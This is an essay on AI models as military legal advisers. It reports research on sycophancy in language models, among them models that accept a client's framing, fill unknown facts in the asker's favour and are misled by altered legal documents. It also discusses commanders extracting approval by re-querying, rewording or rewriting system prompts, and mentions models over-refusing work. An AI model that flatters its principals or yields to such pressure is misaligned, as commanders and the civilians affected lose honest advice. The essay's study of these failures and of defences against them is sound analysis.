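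Its mistake was to accept the client's theory of the case. It treated the dispute as one about unpaid wages and an unauthorised change of job, and spent much of its effort on deadlines and preserving evidence. The client received a well-supported memorandum on how to pursue a claim that would probably fail on the court's view of the facts. The first question should have been whether the employer owed the bonus at all. A lawyer would have looked for a written policy that tied the amount to the job title, asked whether a figure on the pay slip was a promise or an accounting entry, and checked whether a different company had become the employer.

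A reviewer who checked that memorandum against the transcript would have found no errors. Similarly, if every document in a targeting file calls a boat's crew "narco-terrorists", a model can report the file faithfully and still fail to mention that nobody has shown who the crew are.

The gap between coverage and resolution does not prove sycophancy, because a model might also fail to correct a client's mistake if it does not know enough law. Zhang and colleagues would have needed to run each case again with a neutral account of the same facts, as in a paired test, to separate the two explanations. The court's findings are also a slightly unfair standard, since judges had evidence from both sides and the model had only one side's account.

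### Deferential and reticent clients

Zhang and colleagues ran every case with four kinds of client. The cooperative client answered helpfully. The dependent one deferred to the lawyer and was unsure what mattered. The withdrawn one gave short, evasive answers, and the adversarial one challenged the lawyer. Models did worst with the dependent and withdrawn clients, and nearly as well with the adversarial client as with the cooperative one.

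This seems to conflict with the experiments in which objections made models abandon correct answers. But the clients also differed in how much information they volunteered, and people who argue with a lawyer usually reveal facts as they do. An angry colonel who explains at length why the adviser is wrong may give it more useful facts than a polite captain who writes, "Headquarters has confirmed the target, please advise."

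The withdrawn client may be the closest match to military practice. In one case, a client complained about an online post concerning a child and would not say clearly whether the photograph hid the child's face. Kimi K2.6 wrote that the post showed the child's face and real name, rather than recording the point as unknown, and treated the post's allegation of abuse as invented. It resolved none of the facts correctly. A user on GenAI.mil has good reason to be just as evasive, because the rules forbid entering classified information. If a model fills such gaps in favour of the person asking, it will tend to approve operations whose details are secret.

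### Altered legal sources

A principal can supply the law as well as the facts. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues at the University of Bologna tested how models handle altered legal documents. Their benchmark, Legal-Link-EU, has 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of European Union law affects another, for instance by repealing it or extending it to new cases.

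Each model answered from memory, then with the genuine documents, and then with altered ones. The alterations, to details such as dates, exceptions or which rule outranks another, pointed towards a wrong answer without stating it. The instructions allowed the models to discount anything that looked incomplete, irrelevant or misleading. The researchers ran a similar test on medical exam questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

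| Model | Law, from memory | Law, genuine documents | Law, altered documents | Medicine, altered passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 | 11.0 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 18.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 | 13.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 18.8 |

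Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. Six of the seven models scored below that with altered legal documents, which means the documents led them to wrong answers rather than merely confusing them. Gemini's score fell from 70.5% from memory to 14% with the altered documents, so it must have given up about four-fifths of the answers it had got right. Altering only a fifth of the passages was enough to lower GPT-OSS 20B's score to about 36%, from 88% with the genuine documents.

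Molfetta and colleagues also argue that models are more easily misled in law than in medicine, because medical facts are stable while legal validity depends on dates and authority. Their figures support this broader conclusion less well. The two GPT-OSS models did clearly worse in law and Gemini did slightly worse, but the other four did worse in medicine. The comparison is also uneven, since the legal questions were about the supplied documents, while the medical passages only gave background.

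They also argue that larger models resist less. Llama, with 8 billion parameters, did resist better than GPT-OSS with 120 billion, but the two models come from different companies and were trained differently. Within a family, size made little difference. The larger Qwen model resisted slightly better than the smaller one, and the two GPT-OSS models were almost equal. The safer conclusion is that greater size and better recall did not protect these models. All seven date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may resist better.

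How suspicious a model should be of the documents it is given is also debatable. A lawyer who receives the official text of a regulation normally trusts it over memory, and should. The models had no way to look up the original. In a headquarters, forgery is probably a smaller danger than a genuine document that gives one side's view, such as an OLC opinion that rests on earlier OLC opinions. If someone uploads a folder of these and asks whether a strike is lawful, the model may treat them as the law itself. The folder would contain no sign that most outside specialists disagree.

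### A superior's finding in the file

An AI adviser is less able than OLC to question what it is told. A staff judge advocate can ask the intelligence officer how anyone knows that the men on the boat belong to a cartel. A model on GenAI.mil sees what the user types or uploads and what it can find on the open web. If that material includes the sentence "The president has determined that the United States is in an armed conflict with this group", the sentence is good evidence that the president made the determination but much weaker evidence that the conflict exists.

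Any approval that relies on such a sentence therefore means that the strike is lawful if the finding is correct. That condition is easily lost as the answer moves from a captain's screen to a colonel's briefing slide. In the American executive branch, the adviser may also have to apply the finding, because the president's and attorney general's views of the law bind the staff it works for. The adviser can still state who made the finding and that it has not tested it.

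An adviser needs to examine only the premises that would change its answer if they were false, since one that disputed every premise would be useless to a commander with ten minutes to decide. Whether there was an armed conflict made no difference to the legality of striking the survivors clinging to the wreckage, so a model could call that order unlawful without taking any view on the president's determination. For the crew of an intact boat, whether the strike is an attack on an enemy or the killing of a suspect depends on that determination, and an answer that didn't mention it would mislead the commander.

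## Overruling, replacing or re-instructing the adviser

A principal whose adviser will not change its answer can still get approval from somebody else by listening to a different lawyer, appointing new ones, or restricting the sources that lawyers rely on. American administrations have taken each of these steps since 2011, and each time others noticed and objected. The same steps are quicker and much easier to hide with a language model.

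### Libya and the meaning of "hostilities"

On 19 March 2011 American ships and aircraft began attacking Muammar Gaddafi's forces in Libya, under a Security Council resolution on protecting civilians. Congress had not voted on the attacks. Under the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 statute, a president who sends forces into "hostilities" must report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must then end the operation within 60 days unless Congress authorises it, with up to 30 more days to withdraw the troops safely. President Obama reported on 21 March, so the 60 days ran out on 20 May, but the bombing went on until October.

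Caroline Krass, the acting head of OLC, had signed the opinion that approved the start of the operation. But she and Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's general counsel, told the White House that American forces were engaged in hostilities, as The New York Times reported that June. In their view, Obama had to end or scale back the American role by the deadline. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, and Bauer, then White House counsel, disagreed. Obama accepted Koh's reading.

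The ordinary meaning of "hostilities" supported Krass and Johnson, since American aircraft and drones were firing missiles at a government's army. The House committee that worked on the bill in 1973 also said it preferred "hostilities" to "armed conflict" because the term was broader and could cover a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired. Congress wanted the deadline to force a vote on wars that presidents had started alone, and a narrow definition lets a president avoid that vote.

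Koh defended the other reading before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The statute does not define "hostilities", and in 1975 government lawyers told Congress they took it to mean American units actively exchanging fire with enemy units. Koh relied on four limits in Libya: the mission was narrow, American troops were in little danger, the fighting was unlikely to escalate, and after NATO took command the United States mostly refuelled and guided other countries' aircraft, though it carried out some strikes itself. He added that he might have reached a different conclusion if any one of these had been absent.

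Koh's reading had support in how earlier presidents had treated the statute, but it oddly makes an enemy easier to bomb without a vote the less able that enemy is to shoot back. Krass and Johnson seem to have had the better reading of the text, and Koh's looks more like a respectable defence of a plan the president wanted to continue.

OLC normally collects other agencies' views and then decides the legal question. This time the White House informally asked Krass and the other lawyers for their views, and Obama chose among them, so OLC never issued a formal opinion for him to overrule. Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, called this a worse precedent than the interrogation memoranda, which had at least come from the office responsible for such questions.

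Obama's defenders could reply that the president, who is responsible for carrying out the law, may take advice from any of the government's lawyers. Nobody seems to have asked Krass to say something she did not believe, and Koh had to explain his position to hostile senators in public. Choosing among lawyers in this way is more candid than wearing down one lawyer until the answer changes. But a president with a dozen senior lawyers will often find one who sincerely holds the convenient view, so the lawyer's sincerity is weak evidence that the view is right.

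### Dismissing lawyers and reviewing their offices

In February 2025 Secretary Hegseth removed the most senior judge advocates. Just Security's *Armed Forces Need Military Justice Review Panel* lists the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force among those removed, while Defense One's *Hegseth memo calls for sweeping, open-ended review of Pentagon's legal system* (2026) also includes the Navy's. The accounts probably differ because the Navy's judge advocate general had recently retired and a deputy was filling the post.

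Hegseth said at the time that he wanted lawyers who gave "sound constitutional advice" and were not "roadblocks". He also complained that a small circle of officers had been choosing its own successors. In a 2024 book, he recalled a judge advocate in Iraq whose briefing on when soldiers could shoot would, he thought, probably get them killed. A defence secretary who thinks the senior lawyers habitually confuse caution with law may fairly want different ones. Lawyers can err by forbidding too much as well as by allowing too much, and rules of engagement are often stricter than the law of armed conflict requires.

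Critics replied that he had not identified any legal opinion that the dismissed officers had got wrong. Without an example, other lawyers have to guess what the mistake was, and the safest assumption is that the officers were dismissed for saying no to commanders. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers* (2026) bases a similar objection on the oath that judge advocates swear to the Constitution, and argues that their advice helps ensure that the military "serves the nation, not any party, faction, or individual leader".

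It is hard to know whether the dismissals changed anyone's advice, because lawyers who soften an opinion out of fear do not usually record it. If Southern Command's senior judge advocate did object to the boat strikes that August, the dismissals did not silence everyone. Turnover at the top has continued. *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected* (Rutledge, 2026) reported that Brigadier General Eric Widmar, legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was leaving nearly a year before the end of the usual term. Widmar gave personal reasons. Past and current senior officers told ProPublica they saw a worrying pattern, but his departure alone is not evidence of pressure.

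Hegseth has also been reorganising the offices. In March 2026 he ordered the "ruthless, no-excuses review" of the services' legal work that led to the memorandum on operational law described earlier, and said the department's legal support needed a "hard reset", according to the department's own report, *Hegseth calls for assessment, alignment of DOW legal functions, operations* (Olay, 2026). In the same announcement, he said commanders needed "agile, independent" legal advice (MilitarySpot, *Hegseth Calls for Assessment of DOW Legal Operations*, 2026).

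In May Hegseth set up a panel to examine the whole military legal system, under the department's general counsel, Earl Matthews. Congress had already created the Military Justice Review Panel to do part of this work, with 13 independent experts who reported to Congress. They delivered a 238-page review at the end of 2024, and Hegseth disbanded the panel the next year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system* (2026). Just Security objected that he was reviving the panel in a form he controlled.

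Hegseth has denied that he means to weaken the lawyers. "This is not about tearing anything down," he said in the video announcing the panel, transcribed in STARRS's *Secretary Hegseth Announces Department Wide Review of the Military Legal System*. He promised a stronger, more modern corps that would "uphold the rule of law". Deseret News found military lawyers' reactions mixed, and some agree that the system needs reform.

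On 4 November 2026 the department published a story headed *Pentagon Official Discusses Forthcoming Review of Military Legal System*, which Semblen (2026) lists among government communications. If this is the review that Hegseth announced in May, it was still to come six months later. A long review can affect advice before it recommends anything, because judge advocates may be giving unwelcome answers to people with a say in the future of their office.

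### Withdrawing the old opinions

A principal can also leave the lawyers in place and change what they may cite. On 8 October 2026 the Air Force reminded its judge advocates that all earlier opinions and policy memoranda of its judge advocate general had lost their authority on 1 September. The opinions went back 55 years. Savage (2026) published the notice and the Air Force's explanation in *Top Air Force JAG Rescinds 55 Years of Legal Opinions*.

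Major General Christopher Eason, who withdrew them, was Hegseth's choice to replace the lawyer dismissed in 2025. Eason came from the Oklahoma National Guard, whereas all his predecessors had risen as active-duty judge advocates.

The Air Force's stated reason is that old legal opinions often rely on regulations and statutes that have since changed, so treating them as binding creates legal risk. It had published no new opinions since 2021 and had stored the old ones in scattered files that some offices could not easily search. It now wants legal advice to rely on current statutes, executive orders and departmental publications, and it is building a searchable archive of the old opinions.

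This would be a good reason for withdrawing the outdated opinions, but it does not explain why the Air Force also withdrew those that still state the law correctly. People familiar with the opinions told Savage that lawyers had never treated them as binding, because each answered a question about particular facts. The official statement to Savage allowed lawyers to use the opinions as "persuasive analytical authority". But the official notice to the lawyers, which a cautious captain will follow, allowed only "historical context and background research" and told them not to rely on the opinions in advice to commanders.

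The direct effect on military operations is probably small. Most of the subjects Savage lists are administrative, such as promotions, discharges and religious accommodation, and he did not think the story merited an article in The New York Times. Precedents preserve bad reasoning as well as good, as Maurer's complaint about OLC's habit of citing itself shows. But a lawyer who departs from a precedent has to explain why. Once the precedents are gone, an adviser can give this year's commander a different answer from last year's without explaining the change.

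### Why each step is cheaper with a model

Obama's choice between his lawyers reached the newspapers within weeks and led to a Senate hearing. The dismissals made headlines, and within days of the Air Force's notice retired judge advocates were asking each other what it meant. Such reactions put pressure on a principal. But a commander who dislikes a model's answer can close the window, and nobody else will know about the answer unless they read the chat history.

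GenAI.mil offers models from three companies, so a commander can easily get a second opinion. Asking one model repeatedly is just as easy. If a model wrongly approves a particular unlawful operation 5% of the time, 20 independent queries have about a 64% chance of producing at least one approval (1 − 0.95^20).

Real queries are not independent. A model tends to repeat its mistakes when asked the same question again, because its training is the same, and different companies' models have learned from much of the same text. Suppose the 5% is an average over two equally common kinds of operation, one that the model never approves and one that it approves 10% of the time. The chance of at least one approval in 20 queries then falls to about 44%. If the model instead always approved one operation in 20 and never approved the rest, the chance would stay at 5% however many times it was asked. But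 people reword a question after each refusal, which can raise the chance of an approval above any of these figures.

An approval obtained by asking repeatedly is weak evidence that an operation is lawful. Suppose the model approves lawful operations 90% of the time and unlawful ones 5% of the time, and that a colonel thinks a strike is equally likely to be lawful or unlawful. An approval from a single query should raise the colonel's estimate that it is lawful to about 95%. If a captain asked 20 times, with independent answers, and forwarded only an approval, the colonel would see the same text, but the estimate should rise to just 61%, because an unlawful strike would usually have produced at least one approval too.

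The organisation that runs a model can also rewrite its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. One new sentence could move an adviser from the best-view standard to the plausible-defence standard for everyone who uses it. Users often cannot see the system prompt, whereas anyone can read the memorandum in which OLC set out its standard. A human lawyer who received different orders would know that they had changed, but a model that starts each conversation afresh has no memory of its earlier instructions. An officer who consulted it last month may assume that it still works the same way.

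Withdrawing sources works in a similar way. Air Force lawyers remember some of the old opinions, and the notice allows their offices to keep copies. But a model that answers from a document library can cite only what is in the library and what it retains from training. The University of Bologna's experiments with altered documents suggest that what it retains is a poor safeguard.

Retraining takes more work because it requires access to the model's internal numbers. Anyone can get that access for an open-weight model like the one Howe and Carroll retrained, but a commercial customer usually has to persuade the supplier to make the change. Such requests are often proper. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude was refusing some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with it to allow uses that suited the agency's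 mission. A ministry that complained about an over-cautious legal adviser would be making much the same request, and the supplier might struggle to tell whether the refusals were mistakes or sound advice.

A customer can also buy a different model. Switching takes some work, because the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before approving it for operational use. But replacing the 5,000 judge advocates on active duty would take many years, and the new ones would have their own training and professional duties.

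### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

GenAI.mil offers models from three companies but does not include Claude, which American defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. Judge Rita Lin gave most of the reasons in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), and the facts she recounted are largely undisputed.

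In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic were discussing whether to add Claude to the platform. The department told the company to remove every restriction from its usage policy and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into all of the department's contracts for AI services.

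Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". The Pentagon considered Anthropic's two restrictions unnecessary because law and military policy already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it.

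Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either designate it a risk to the military supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Lin later remarked that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing business with the company.

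Other companies accepted the department's terms. Canadian Lawyer, citing The Wall Street Journal, names OpenAI and xAI, which makes Grok. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) describes Anthropic as the exception among model-makers. OpenAI's agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed as "safety theater" in a memorandum to staff. Because Amodei runs a competitor, he was not a neutral judge of the contract.

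Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It has won in one and lost in the other. On 27 August 2026 Lin struck down the designation under the first statute, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no chance to respond. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that an appeal was likely.

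Four weeks later the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second statute. The majority found it reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. On the facts before Lin, Anthropic could not reach, alter or switch off a model once the military had deployed it. This addresses the fear of sabotage, but a model could still refuse a task during an operation because of its training.

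On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the ruling leaves American firms open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

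### Who decides what is lawful

A clause that allows any lawful use depends on who decides which uses are lawful. Inside the executive branch, the president and the attorney general decide. OLC has approved the strikes on suspected drug boats, so the Pentagon would consider it lawful for an officer to ask a model to help plan the next one. Many outside specialists would say the officer was using it to prepare a murder. A supplier that agreed with them would struggle to enforce the clause, since it might never learn of the request. Anthropic, for example, could not see the military's prompts.

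Anthropic's two restrictions would not have settled this question either. They ruled out certain uses, lawful or not, and neither covers a strike planned by staff officers and ordered by a commander. Amodei wrote in February that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations" and that military decisions belonged to the department. A Pentagon memorandum accused the company of wanting "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence of this beyond the usage restrictions. An official had based the accusation on the company's offer to consider exceptions to the restrictions in real time, which would have meant telephoning the company for permission.

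The government has a strong case for keeping the decision to itself. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in a statement quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". The arguments for OLC's deference to the president apply more strongly to a company, whose executives may also have commercial reasons for what they allow.

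But these are reasons for letting the government decide whether to carry out an operation, and its reading of the law can still be wrong. OLC withdrew its own general memorandum on interrogation less than two years after issuing it. Courts could settle such disputes with more authority, but neither court in the Anthropic cases had to rule on who interprets "lawful" in the clause. Lin was deciding whether the government had punished the company illegally, and she noted that the department was free to choose its suppliers. The appeals court was deciding how far the secretary may go to protect the military's supply chain.

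The clause creates a circular problem for an AI legal adviser. A commander may ask the adviser whether an operation is lawful, but the adviser's contract leaves that question to the commander's own superiors. Independent advice can still be compatible with the contract, because asking for legal advice is a lawful use whatever the answer, and a clause about permitted uses does not oblige the model to agree with OLC. A model could tell an officer that OLC has approved the boat strikes and that it thinks OLC is wrong, without its supplier breaching the contract.

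The supplier might still worry about the next contract. During the negotiations, Hegseth said that the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". He was talking about Anthropic's restrictions on use, not legal advice, but a company whose model kept telling officers that an approved operation was unlawful would have reason to wonder whether he would object to that too. It could make the next release more agreeable without the Pentagon asking.

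## How the adviser should answer when pressed

An adviser that follows the same written steps for every question is harder to push into an approval, because anyone can later see which step changed and why. The adviser first restates the question neutrally, sorts the facts by how certain they are, and gives its best view of the law, including how confident it is. It then sets out the strongest argument against that view, explains what would change its view, and suggests lawful ways to achieve the same aim.

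Lawyers already work under rules that require much of this. Just Security's *Professional Responsibility and the Boat Strikes* describes the rules for American judge advocates, who must "exercise independent professional judgment and render candid advice". Their client is normally the service branch, although commanders tend to treat the staff judge advocate as their own lawyer. An AI adviser should also treat the organisation as its client, because the army needs to know if a strike would be a crime, even when a colonel may want it approved tonight.

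Model developers have written similar rules. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on OpenAI's rules for its models, lists "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic", with stating assumptions and expressing uncertainty at a lower rank called guidelines. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits never to let customisation override anything ranked above a guideline, and it encourages but does not require organisations with their own ChatGPT subscriptions to do the same. A ministry could therefore follow OpenAI's advice and still switch off the statements of assumptions and uncertainty, which are a large part of the procedure. It would do better to write the procedure's steps into the system prompt, where a reviewer can check them.

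Anthropic trains Claude on a longer document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). A web page of the same name lists the document's honesty norms, which include being calibrated and avoiding "epistemic cowardice", which means giving vague answers to escape a dispute.

### A relay on the roof of an apartment block

In this invented case, two armies are at war and the law of armed conflict undisputedly applies. One army has put a communications relay in a small plant room on the roof of a six-storey apartment block. The relay carries orders to guns that have killed eleven enemy soldiers in two days. The soldiers' commander plans to drop a large bomb on the relay at 02:00, which would destroy the top three floors, where about 40 people lived before the war. The commander's staff have written "building evacuated" in the targeting file without giving a source. The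 commander writes to the AI adviser: "We've confirmed this is a valid target and we're going tonight. Confirm the strike is lawful."

### Restating the question

The adviser should turn that message into a question before answering it. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *Ask Don't Tell*. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and reworded each as a statement, a belief and a conviction. They gave every version to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had two models score the replies for sycophancy. The questions produced almost no sycophancy, while the other versions produced more as the user's certainty rose.

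Dubois and colleagues then had the models rewrite each statement as a question before replying. This reduced sycophancy more than telling them not to be sycophantic did. It worked best when a separate model did the rewriting and passed on only the question. A military system could work the same way, so that the model giving legal advice never sees that the commander has already decided. The rewriter would have to pass on every fact about the operation, though, or the adviser would be assessing a different case.

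The wording of the neutral question also matters. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as naming a cat or choosing a job. On average, they answered yes 71% of the time to questions like "Should I go with Luna?", 48% of the time to questions like "Is Luna the better choice?", and 31% of the time when the latter also named the alternative. Neither option was wrong in Parikh's examples, so the figures may not carry over to law. But "Can we strike the block?" might well get more approvals than "Is this strike lawful or unlawful?" An armed force should pick one wording and use it for every operation, such as "Would this attack, as planned, comply with the law of armed conflict?"

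The adviser can also check what it would have answered if the commanders had wanted the opposite. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) tested six models on contested yes-or-no questions that hinted at the user's view, and measured how much more often a model gave an answer when the hint favoured it than when the hint opposed it. An instruction not to be sycophantic helped some models only partly and made Llama 4 Scout worse. Bhalla and Gligorić then had the models work through five steps, including asking what the answer would be if the user had suggested the reverse and what it would be with no suggestion.

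These steps brought the effect close to zero in most of the models, and Bhalla and Gligorić report that the models still responded to real evidence. For Claude Opus 4.6, the score for the most confident hints fell from 1.40 to 0.02. The scale is logarithmic, so a favourable hint had made an answer about 25 times as common, and now made it only about 5% more common. In the apartment-block case, the adviser would ask itself what it would write if the commander had said, "I don't want to hit this building. Confirm that we can't." If the two answers differ, the commander's wishes have affected at least one of them.

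### Sorting the facts

The adviser should separate what somebody has observed from what somebody has merely written down, because the commander's message and the file mix the two.

| Fact | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The relay is on the roof and working | Established | Intercepted signals from the past 12 hours |
| The relay carries orders to the guns | Established | The signals match the times of the shelling |
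| The building is empty | Asserted | One line in the file, with no source |
| The bomb would destroy only the top three floors | Asserted | A staff estimate |
| Whether anyone is sheltering in the basement | Unknown | |

The relay is a valid target, but that does not settle whether the commander may destroy three floors of homes to hit it. The commander might still tell the adviser to assume that the building is empty. According to Just Security, there is reason to ask whether military lawyers received instructions like this on the boat strikes. Under the Army's rules, a lawyer whose assignment is limited in this way must tell the client about the limit at the earliest opportunity, and it is good practice to do so in writing. An AI adviser can also accept the assumption, as long as its answer begins, "If the building is empty".

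### The conclusion and how sure it is

Proportionality depends on the harm a commander should expect given the available information, not on who turns out to have been inside. Suppose the adviser estimates a 70% chance that the residents are still on those floors, because people often stay in their homes during a war. If the strike would kill all 40 of them, the expected toll is 28 deaths (0.7 × 40). No formula determines how many civilian deaths destroying a relay can justify. But 28 is a great many for a relay the enemy could replace within days, so the adviser concludes, with about 85% confidence, that the strike would be unlawful.

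British government lawyers already give figures like this under the *Attorney General's Legal Guidance* (Attorney General's Office, 2026). They estimate the chance that a legal challenge would succeed and place it in one of four bands, from low (under 30%) to high (over 70%). They must do this even if no court is likely to hear the case. They separately rate how likely a challenge is and how much damage it would do. This separation matters even more for a military adviser, because the people in the apartment block are very unlikely to sue, and that has no bearing on whether killing them would be lawful.

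The full answer can still be short:

> The planned strike on the relay at 02:00 would probably not comply with the law of armed conflict (about 85% confidence). The relay is a lawful target, but about 40 people lived on the floors the bomb would destroy, and the file gives no source for the claim that they have left. The best argument for the strike is that the relay directs guns that are killing soldiers every day and that the staff believe the building is empty. Reliable evidence that the top floors are empty could change this answer. A smaller missile aimed at the plant room would put far fewer people at risk, and jamming the relay might put none at risk.

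The answer includes the opposing argument partly to prevent omissions like those in the 2002 interrogation memorandum, and also to show the commander that the adviser has already considered the obvious reply. The Attorney General's Office wants "full merits" advice, which assesses the arguments on both sides, wherever a decision carries significant legal risk. The Office of Legal Counsel also expects its lawyers to consider all reasonable counterarguments, including ones that no agency has raised.

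An adviser that names what would change its answer commits itself to those conditions before the pressure starts. If Lord Goldsmith had listed in January 2003 what would persuade him that the war was lawful, the Cabinet could have checked in March whether anyone had supplied it. The adviser should not treat the list as exhaustive, because the commander may produce something nobody expected.

The alternatives the adviser offers have to change the operation, not just its description. The Army's rules distinguish analysing the legal aspects of questionable conduct from recommending ways to commit a crime with impunity. The adviser can legitimately suggest a smaller missile, but not that the staff reclassify the residents as enemy supporters.

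### New surveillance and a superior's approval

The commander sends a surveillance report. A drone with a thermal camera watched the block for four hours last night and detected nobody on the top three floors. The adviser had asked for this kind of evidence, so it should revise its answer. The size of the revision depends on how often the camera would miss people who were there. Suppose the camera would detect nobody 90% of the time if the floors were empty, and 30% of the time if residents were inside, because thick walls and curtains hide body heat. The chance that residents are there falls from 70% to about 44% (0.7 × 0.3, divided by 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9), and the expected toll from the bomb falls from 28 to about 18.

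The missile would endanger only the top floor, where 12 people used to live, so its expected toll is now about five. An aircraft carrying one can arrive at 05:00. The adviser might reply, "The surveillance report changes my advice. A missile strike at 05:00 is now probably lawful (about 75%). The bomb at 02:00 is still probably unlawful, but I am less confident of that (70%, down from 85%)." The missile's availability counts against using the bomb, because attackers must take feasible precautions and a three-hour wait is probably feasible. If the camera had shown a family cooking on the fifth floor, the adviser should have been just as ready to judge an attack less likely to be lawful.

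The commander would rather not wait, and next writes that the legal office at division, the headquarters above, has approved using the bomb. The adviser should not change its conclusion unless the approval comes with reasons. Another lawyer's opinion is some evidence about the law, and a human judge advocate would reasonably take it seriously. But division may have relied on the words "building evacuated" when it approved the strike, in which case its approval adds nothing.

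The adviser should therefore ask for division's analysis. A Just Security article argues that the Army's rules expressly permit a lawyer to make this request. Higher headquarters may refuse the request but has no good reason to resent it. If the analysis contains a fact or legal authority that the adviser lacked, the adviser should treat it like the surveillance report. Until it receives the analysis, the adviser can add one sentence to the document: "Division's legal office considers the bomb strike lawful, but the adviser made this assessment without seeing that office's reasons."

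### Anger, a deadline and a calm decision

The commander writes, "You are getting my people killed. I have ten minutes. Yes or no?" The anger should not affect the answer. The adviser should still check the message for new facts, because an angry commander may mention that the shelling has doubled, which would increase the military gain from destroying the relay. The only new fact here is the deadline, which should make the answer shorter: "Bomb at 02:00: no, probably unlawful. Missile at 05:00: yes, probably lawful. Ten-minute review."

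Less forceful messages may be harder to resist. Parikh added a tag to each statement, as in "Luna is the better choice, right?" and "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" The hesitant version got 27 percentage points more agreement on average. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" and then asked whether it was the better choice, agreement rose by 24 points compared with the neutral question, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. An adviser that resists a shouting colonel might therefore still agree with a captain who writes, "We've settled on the bomb. Is it lawful?"

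In Bhalla and Gligorić's experiments, phrasing the hint as a command was the most consistent way to shift a model's answer, and the effect grew with the user's certainty. Commanders routinely give orders, so a system for military use particularly needs protection against this phrasing.

### The best argument in favour

The commander tries a different request: "Give me only the best argument for the bomb." The adviser should write it, because a commander may need to put the case to division or find out how strong it is. The adviser is now writing a different kind of document, but its view hasn't changed. It can argue forcefully as long as it includes nothing false. It may write that the staff assessed the building as empty and that a drone detected nobody on the top floors, but not that the building is empty.

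Arguing a side on request is not lying, provided everyone knows what is happening. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, notes that Anthropic classes playing devil's advocate as a "performative assertion", a statement that neither side takes as the speaker's own view. The commander knows this, but an officer at division who receives the page an hour later may not. The label therefore has to be part of the text:

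> This is the strongest argument for the bomb strike, written at the commander's request. It is not an assessment of whether the strike is lawful. The current assessment is that the strike is probably unlawful (70%).

The label should include the percentage, because readers learn too little from the word "argument" alone. According to the Law Gazette, Richard Hermer, Attorney General under the previous prime minister, Keir Starmer, told MPs that ministers had heard a policy had a "respectable legal argument" behind it without learning what the phrase meant.

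### Deleting the doubts

Finally, the commander orders the adviser to delete everything in its assessment except "The relay is a lawful target." That sentence is true, but on its own it would mislead readers. If the commander wants a shorter document, the adviser can remove its reasoning, the opposing argument and the table of facts. It should keep the conclusion on the bomb, the level of confidence and any assumption the conclusion depends on.

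The adviser could offer this version: "Bomb strike probably unlawful (70%). Missile strike at 05:00 probably lawful (75%)." It should add that a shorter text would misstate the advice. The Attorney General's Office requires that after anyone edits the section on legal risk in a paper for ministers, a lawyer must check that it still reflects the advice. An armed force could likewise require staff to send edited advice back to the adviser before it goes up the chain of command, although a commander could still summarise the advice in their own words and under their own name.

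### Which standard an AI adviser should use

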